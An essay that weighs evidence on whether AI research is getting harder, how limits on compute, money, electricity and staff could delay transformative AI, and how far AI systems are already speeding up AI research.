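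| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Tadepalli also lists two 2025 estimates in the same broad range. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Houlden gave a central value of 1.2. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these studies share data. Most of the estimates for language models assume that efficiency triples each year. If Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain is closer to the truth, the steady-growth formula gives estimates about twice as high.

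Deciding whose research to count is also hard. Language models use "residual connections," a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind them. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the laboratories. Including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from outside the laboratories may contribute less than their number suggests if many fail on the largest models.

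### Are AI papers getting harder to write?

Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs that the burden of knowledge is growing in AI. The data cover 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 widely cited preprints from the later years of that period. In both groups, the average numbers of co-authors and references per paper rose over time, and they rose faster among the preprints. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

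Harrison takes both trends as signs of a heavier burden, but customs may have changed too. A commenter on the post suggested that graduate students now have to publish more, and that they can do this partly by adding their names to each other's papers. Harrison accepted that cultural explanations are possible and called the data a weak update to a fairly strong prior belief. The studies of mathematics and economics looked only at authors' first publications, partly to avoid counting the habits of senior researchers, but Harrison's analysis was not limited in this way.

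Team sizes and reference lists don't measure progress, so they can't show whether, or how much, research productivity fell. But they cast some doubt on using paper counts to measure research effort. The same commenter suspected that the number of AI papers has risen faster than the number of AI researchers. If so, estimates based on papers overstate how fast the workforce grew, and r per researcher is higher than they imply.

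### Discoveries or larger computers?

The most serious problem with all these estimates is that some algorithmic improvements only help much at large scale. Laboratories were greatly increasing their training compute throughout the period the data cover, so some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from buying more chips.

Ho compares two language models to illustrate why the usual figures are suspicious. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Yet the two models are built in broadly similar ways, and it is hard to find enough separate inventions to explain a gain that large.

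Gundlach and colleagues tested one possible explanation by training small models with older and newer methods. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design for processing text. To perform equally well, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer at 10^15 computing operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. The efficiency gain from switching to transformers therefore grows with the size of the training run.

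This can look like a stream of new ideas. Between the two smaller runs, compute rises 30-fold and the transformer's advantage rises about fourfold, although the algorithms are the same. Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, so a laboratory keeping that pace would increase its compute 30-fold in a little over two years. An economist who compared its models with the old LSTM would record a fourfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, even if nobody had discovered anything in that time.

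The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied give a combined gain of more than 20,000-fold when extrapolated to models of 10^23 operations. Most of that gain comes from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between making a model larger and giving it more data. The other innovations contributed little, and their effect didn't seem to depend on scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier credited the transformer with only about a fifth of nine years of progress, but their method didn't let its advantage grow with scale.

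If scaling explains part of the measured gain, existing estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stops growing. In the example where staff double and efficiency triples, if half of the growth rate came from larger training runs, discoveries would account for only a 1.7-fold gain a year, and r would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Counting experiment compute as research effort doesn't correct this, because the larger runs use their compute for training, after the research is finished.

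Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Beyond that point, better methods would bring no benefit until larger computers became available. But they also point out that laboratories may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers who expected a fixed supply would have had more reason to look for methods that work well without additional compute. Past progress could therefore understate what researchers might find if compute stopped growing.

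The largest of these experiments used about 10^18 operations, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. Developers have replaced raw internet text with carefully filtered and artificially generated material, and some now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

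Spending on better data is also a research input that the estimates above leave out, so if it has grown faster than staff and compute, the estimates of r are too high. Some of the apparent efficiency comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. That comparison doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model, without which the small one would have needed more.

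Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A laboratory with many researchers and few chips might therefore miss the most valuable ideas.

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data won't settle much of this. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing how much each team improves its algorithms. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. For frontier models, this test would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations could afford.

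## Why might it delay transformative AI?

If r for AI research is about 1, as several estimates suggest, algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at its present rate only if research effort grows just as fast. AI laboratories have kept progress steady by multiplying their staff and computing power every year, but they can't do this for long, because they would soon need more money, electricity and people than exist. Once research effort grows more slowly, progress would slow too, delaying AGI unless it is close enough for the laboratories to reach first.

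### How long would the delay be?

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that efficiency is now tripling every year, and that AGI requires a further 1,000-fold gain. That last figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how far away AGI is on this scale. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, similarly argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that even a perfect extrapolation of METR's time horizons wouldn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to it.

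When both exponents are 1, a given amount of effort adds the same absolute amount to efficiency now or later. If efficiency A and effort E both start at 1, the idea production function becomes:

dA/dt = ln 3 × E

Efficiency has to rise by 999, and today's effort adds ln 3, or about 1.10, per year. The gain therefore takes about 909 years of research at today's level, and the date of AGI depends on how quickly laboratories can do that much work. If effort keeps tripling every year, they finish in 6.3 years and do two thirds of the work in the final 12 months. If effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, they need 14.6 years.

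| Growth of research effort | Years to a 10-fold gain | Years to a 100-fold gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.6 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| 4.3 percent a year | 7.0 | 37 | 86 |
| None | 8.2 | 90 | about 900 |

The third row uses the historical growth of American research effort in Bloom and colleagues' data as a rough guide to the growth a large, mature research workforce can sustain.

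Slower growth in effort takes several years to have its full effect. If effort grows 1.5-fold a year, efficiency still rises 2.4-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the fourth, then approaches 1.5-fold. If AGI is only a 10-fold gain away, the slowdown therefore delays it by a year and a half, compared with more than eight years for a 1,000-fold gain. A later slowdown would cause less delay. If effort tripled every year for three more years before its growth fell to 1.5-fold, the 1,000-fold gain would take 9.6 years instead of 14.6.

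The 900-year figure depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, a research force of constant size would need about 56 years, still nine times as long as it would take if efficiency kept tripling. The calculation covers only algorithms, and more and better chips would continue to improve AI directly.

### Which inputs could run short?

Money is the easiest limit to observe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build much of the world's AI infrastructure. Their capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, fell by 70 percent to $62 billion over 12 months.

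These companies now need outside money. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors have become uneasy. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value the day after it reported results, although slower growth in its search business contributed.

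The delay argument concerns how fast spending grows, and doesn't imply that spending is about to drop. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, and LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion. Those totals would be 37 to 59 percent above the middle of this year's planned range, assuming the bank's estimate covers the same companies.

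Until now, the largest cloud companies have increased their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips also become around 30 percent more cost-effective each year. On these figures, the already enormous amount of computing power that the companies buy annually would grow roughly 1.8- to 2.1-fold in 2027, a modest slowdown from 2.2-fold.

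The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. Their share was still rising in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

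When that room runs out, the laboratories can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips. This spending is already approaching 1 percent of world output, and five doublings would take it to about 32 percent if output grew little. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up the economy. But it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years after annual spending levels off.

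Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes around half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion must therefore wait longer each time. In this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster is delayed from about 2030 to 2035.

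So far, this slowdown hasn't appeared in the laboratories' budgets. The lead-time estimate was based on OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president later testified that it would triple its compute spending in 2026, to $50 billion. Some signs of strain have appeared further down the supply chain. Microsoft spent less than analysts predicted in the third quarter of 2026, partly because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

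A laboratory could hide a shortage of compute for a year or two by moving chips from experiments to final training runs. Its models would continue to grow at the usual pace, but it would run fewer experiments, so its algorithmic progress would slow later.

Electricity may be the hardest input to obtain. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably supply the chips and money, but no existing industrial site used that much power. Developers might avoid this problem by splitting a training run across several locations. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about the other obstacles. If laboratories' revenue continues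 to triple every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the required investment.

The supply of researchers has a more obvious limit. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would have about 5 million after seven and a half years. Laboratories can expand quickly while they recruit from universities and other software companies, but eventually their growth depends on how fast people can train for the work, unless AI systems take over some of it.

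A hiring limit alone would still let total research effort grow quickly. The earlier estimate of r gave staff a weight of one third and compute a weight of two thirds. With those weights, if staff numbers were frozen while compute grew 3.3-fold a year, effort would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. Effort would grow more slowly, about 1.8-fold a year, if compute growth fell to 1.5-fold while staff kept growing 2.5-fold.

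### What would slower compute growth do to capabilities?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the idea production function to METR's time horizons. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that experiment compute is the only research effort. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then in steady growth:

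growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent, which they estimate at about 0.45. In this formula, a compute slowdown slows the growth of both training runs (represented by the 1) and experiments (represented by the r). If r is about 1, these two effects are about equal. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

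The result requires γ to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude, although it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive. If the flattening is real, delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

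The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems are forecast to complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. As in the toy calculation, harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

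The dates are outdated because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, and METR has since measured faster growth. The proportional relation could still hold, but it implies that researchers, human or AI, can do little to make up for missing compute. When the paper includes human staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have probably grown faster than that, which would make the reduction slightly smaller still if hiring continued.

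METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), shows why growth rates matter so much. Halving every measured time horizon would delay the projected date when AI can do one-month tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the horizon's doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this. The offset will be smaller if progress in algorithms also depends on compute for experiments.

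Ord thinks the slowdown is near. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026." He expected some gains in the meantime, estimating that laboratories could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. Five months later, he added that some of the early growth in AI compute came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip production toward AI, neither of which they can repeat indefinitely.

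His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from roughly three years to more than a century. He counts AI as transformative only if systems are capable of taking over the world, in a period when science and technology advance twice as fast as before. The wide interval fits the delay argument, because AI could arrive while inputs are still growing quickly, but if it doesn't, the remaining progress could take much longer.

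### How do skeptics use the Bloom findings?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists." They describe the work of Bloom and colleagues as concerning for this group because research productivity seems to be halving about every 13 years, "not doubling as would be expected by the transformationalists." If researchers have already made the easy innovations, progress from AI may soon slow down.

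According to economic research on bottlenecks, slow innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that depends on it. If research also becomes less productive, each bottleneck takes more research to remove than the last. Fast progress in AI software might then do little for the economy until slower fields such as energy or manufacturing caught up.

Forecasts of fast progress don't require research productivity to rise, so the comparison with doubling is mistaken. Moore's law held for four decades while productivity in chip research fell 18-fold. A 13-year halving time also isn't much of an obstacle at the rate AI laboratories are growing. Offsetting it takes about 5.3 percent more effort a year, and a laboratory that grows 2.5-fold a year adds that much in three weeks.

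A better skeptical argument is that the history of Moore's law is weak evidence that AI progress can remain steady for another 40 years. Chip companies had to double their research effort about once a decade, which an expanding industry could afford, but AI laboratories have been more than doubling theirs every year. If effort has to keep growing that fast, it will reach a limit sooner.

It is still unclear when the limit will bind. Fisher and Severini discuss the forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In 2005 he applied this to internet use and expected it to stabilize at around 72 percent of the population. American internet use is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis was right that the figure must have a ceiling, but knowing this didn't help much in predicting how high it would be. The futurist Ray Kurzweil,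 his main opponent, says they disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten.

### Doesn't the trend already include the decline?

Forecasters who extrapolate past trends can reply that diminishing returns are nothing new. In a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), the commenter gwern argued that returns in AI have diminished from the start, and that researchers measured how quickly before they used those measurements to design and forecast language models. His note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* adds that such returns should surprise people only when they are worse than the known trends imply. He is writing about the returns to larger training runs, but the same logic applies to research.

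The past trend in algorithmic efficiency already reflects the decline in progress per researcher, so Bloom and colleagues' evidence of that decline is no reason to forecast slower progress than the trend implies. The trend would change only if research effort grew at a different rate or returns worsened faster than before.

Worsening returns alone could cause a long delay. If β rose from 1 to 2 today while effort continued to triple, the 1,000-fold gain in the toy calculation would take about 12 years instead of 6.3. There is little direct evidence of such a change, but the estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to rule out a gradual one. The case for slower growth in inputs is stronger, because it is based on budgets, construction times and the size of the world economy.

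Some optimistic forecasts account for slower growth in inputs but not for how that would slow research. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that even if AI investment stabilizes as a share of the economy, algorithms will improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, together giving a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. But algorithms have improved that fast while research effort was growing rapidly. If r is 1 and effort grows only as fast as hardware improves, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 1.4-fold a year, and each tenfold gain then takes 3.4 years.

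Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and conservatively round the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute. If investment stops growing, they still expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. But if r is 1 and research effort grows only through hardware gains, the combined gain from hardware and algorithms would settle at 2.25-fold a year, or about 3,300-fold over ten years. The ten-year gain would be somewhat larger because algorithmic progress would take a few years to slow down.

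## What could cancel the delay, or bring AI sooner?

The delay argument assumes that nothing makes up for slower growth in staff and computing power. There are four counterarguments to this for the years before AI systems can do all the research themselves. Laboratories might spend more on ideas as they get more expensive, automate research because researchers are scarce, or buy more chips to make up for a lack of ideas. The AI they already have might also help more and more. Only the automation argument gives a reason why falling research productivity would itself bring AI sooner, and nobody seems to have estimated how strong that effect is. The other three describe ways to offset a delay, or correct forecasts that left something out.

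### Would laboratories pay more for harder ideas?

When ideas get harder to find, a given improvement costs more. People sometimes spend more on something they badly want when its price rises, and AI developers might do the same because they are competing for a very large prize.

Extra spending could cancel the delay, but it is unlikely to bring AI sooner. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency used to cost a laboratory $1 billion and now costs $2 billion. If the laboratory pays the full $2 billion, it stays on schedule. If it raises its budget to only $1.5 billion, it falls behind despite spending more. AI would arrive sooner only if the laboratory bought more progress at the higher price than it would have bought at the lower one, and buyers rarely do that.

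Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. But investors and customers are paying for what AI can do, and would presumably pay at least as much if further research were easy.

Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips, data and research that make AI more capable. When ideas get harder to find, each dollar spent on research buys less progress, which weakens that part of the loop. They haven't yet estimated how strong the loop is. They point out that laboratories still get most of their money from investors, so budgets depend more on expectations than on current revenue. There seems to be no estimate of how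 much extra laboratories spend because ideas have become harder to find.

### Would a shortage of researchers speed up automation?

A laboratory that employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each would save $100 million a year if an AI system took over a tenth of their work. If new ideas become harder to find and the laboratory needs 5,000 researchers to keep up the same pace, the same system would save $500 million a year, and more if competition for staff pushes up salaries. An automation project that used to be too expensive may then be worthwhile. Since automating research requires many of the abilities that define AGI, more investment in it could bring AGI sooner.

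Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that innovators concentrate on ways to use less of whatever is expensive. The effect would outweigh the delay only if the extra work on automation saved more time than laboratories lose because ideas are harder to find. It might not, because ideas for automating research may be getting harder to find too. Cunningham and colleagues leave both directed technical change and the decision to automate for future work.

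Laboratories' behavior doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI has greatly increased the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding, as we would expect if researchers were scarce. But AI coding tools also improved greatly over the same period, and laboratories would have used better tools even if researchers weren't scarce.

At least one company, the AI research agent developer Weco AI, presents automated research as an answer to diminishing returns. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, tests each version on AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers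 had developed over two years scored 0.749. The new agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites.

Automation evidently replaced some expensive engineering here, but it changed only the code around the language models. When the researchers had an improved agent look for further improvements, they couldn't clearly distinguish its performance from that of the engineers' version. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think such gains can outpace the growing difficulty of research.

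### Can laboratories buy chips instead of ideas?

A laboratory short of ideas can still train larger models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If the growth rate of efficiency fell by half, to about 1.7-fold a year, the growth rate of effective compute would fall by only about a fifth. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some efficiency gains increase with scale, so a larger training run can get more out of existing ideas.

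Making up the whole loss would be expensive, because training compute would have to grow 7.8-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The leading laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025. But if the laboratories bought more chips, they would reach the limits on money, chips and electricity sooner.

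More compute can offset falling research productivity for some years, but chips don't become cheaper or more plentiful because ideas are harder to find. A forecast that applied the decline in research productivity to all AI progress, including the part that comes from hardware, would put transformative AI too late. Nobody seems to have estimated how much additional compute laboratories buy because ideas have become harder to find.

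### How much time could AI's help save?

AI can speed up human researchers' work without matching their abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

The toy calculation from the previous section gives an idea of how much time this help could save if β and λ are 1 and AGI requires a further 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The table compares AI help that doubles research effort once, starting today, with help that grows continuously and doubles effort again every year.

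| Growth of other research effort | Years without AI's help | Years if AI doubles effort once | Years if AI's multiplier doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 6.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 14.6 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| 4.3 percent a year | 86 | 70 | 8.8 |

While other effort is still tripling, help that doubles it once saves less than eight months, because the laboratory would soon have reached that level anyway. The same help saves more time when other effort grows more slowly, but if growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold, this help recovers only 1.7 of the 8.3 years lost. The help would have to keep doubling to cancel the whole delay.

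As in the earlier toy model, falling research productivity makes AI's help less valuable. If doubling effort permanently doubled the growth rate, it would save more than three years here instead of about seven and a half months. This help makes a forecast too late only if the forecaster left it out. The trend of the past two years already includes some of it.

### How much is AI helping so far?

Most of the data come from Anthropic, which sells the models being assessed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity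 of code, not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Claude has improved fastest at work with a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Claude agents worked on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of a performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

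People had chosen that problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic thinks people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust, though this advantage may be shrinking. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, then asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the human 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment in general, because the test used only moments when the researcher's choice could be improved, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

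In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, doing large parts under close direction. It does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

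IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index therefore relies on Anthropic's own AI as the judge. It also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude finishes a task in an hour and nobody checks the result for a week, the task still counts as Claude-led.

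Delays of this kind seem to matter. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company considers this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If AI does half of a project four times as fast, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

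Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research as a whole is therefore much lower than fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

There is less evidence from outside the company. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes an analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, partly because it depends on what companies choose to release.

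### Is the help strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to test for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. One point is a small improvement, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last. Researchers who use it get more done and make algorithms more efficient, which raises the next model's score. If that one-point gain leads to a further gain of more than one point, each round of improvement is larger than the one before, and the acceleration sustains itself.

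The calculation takes r to be about 1, so that 15 percent more research eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. In Epoch AI's data, training compute that is 1 percent higher goes with a score about 0.065 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. A 15 percent gain in efficiency is then worth about one point. Progress therefore sustains itself if:

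r × 6.5 × research gain per point > 1

With r at 1, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so the authors assume it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The authors spread the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll evenly over those 16 points, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point.

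At 9 percent, one point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on. The feedback adds about 1.3 points to the original one before it dies out. AI's help could therefore speed up progress considerably without passing the threshold.

The fourfold figure behind this estimate is probably too high. Respondents were guessing how much they would have produced without AI, and METR has found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Respondents were also judging their own output, which is only one part of research effort. If labor has a weight of one third, as in the earlier estimate of r, quadrupling labor raises total effort only 1.6-fold. The poll concerned Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8.

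| Assumption about AI's help | Research gain per point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain in all research | 9% |
| Research twice as fast | 4% |
| Fourfold gain in labor only | 3% |
| Fourfold gain in all research, all of it in the last 8 points | 17% |

The last row shows how the calculation could be too pessimistic. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next point will add, and an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. If efficiency grows 2.2-fold a year, r is about 0.7 and each point has to add 22 percent. If it grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and each point has to add only 7 percent, which is below the rough estimate of 9 percent.

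The evidence as a whole suggests that AI's help was below the threshold on average, but it is weak evidence about the most recent models. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why does progress still look steady?

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166. Over those two years, AI went from playing a minor role in AI research to playing a large one, but there was no obvious change in the trend of the highest score.

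Both can be true if research is getting harder. When r is 1, efficiency keeps tripling every year only if research effort also triples every year, and AI can supply part of that growth. If AI's help doubled total effort over 18 months, it would account for about 40 percent of the growth needed, and people and chips would have to supply only about 1.9-fold growth a year. AI would then be preventing a slowdown without producing a visible acceleration.

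Other inputs don't seem to have slowed enough for this explanation to work. If staff and compute kept growing at their old pace and AI helped as well, progress should have sped up, even with the usual diminishing returns. The trend would have stayed the same only if research were becoming harder more quickly than before, or if AI had helped less or more recently than the headline figures suggest. Timing could explain a lot, because Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026, and a model released in September reflects many months of earlier work.

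### Easy improvements and hard ones

Returns to AI's work could also fall faster than returns to human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but reach only the lower branches. People work more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of improvements within AI's reach, the share that nobody has found yet is:

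h e^(−pH − qM) + (1 − h) e^(−pH)

H is spending on human research and M is spending on AI agents, while p and q are the rates at which each finds improvements. M appears only in the first term, so in this model agents cannot find the harder improvements, however much is spent on them.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, AI can find half of them, and it works five times as fast as people for the same money. One unit of spending is the amount that lets people without AI find 63 of the improvements.

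| Units spent | Found by people alone | Found by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 | 63 | 50 |
| 2 | 86 | 50 |

AI agents are well ahead at first, but then stop making progress. A sensible laboratory would spend about 0.28 units on agents, enough to find three quarters of the improvements within their reach, and the rest of its budget on people. The agents would give the laboratory a one-time gain without changing the rate at which human effort finds the remaining improvements. In most other models, by contrast, AI either makes human researchers permanently more productive or adds workers who can do everything a person can.

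In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could contribute about a week of professional work to a heavily optimized algorithm in March 2026. In another, they put the same contribution at about a month. In either case, running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR (2026) similarly expects agents to achieve less, compared with people, on problems that other agents have already worked on.

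Their examples mostly fit the model. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and only four recent records credited AI. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method that people developed, saved 21 percent. This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon came when training still took half an hour and there was much more left to improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on similar code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of around 11 percent. He said the gains were real but not groundbreaking.

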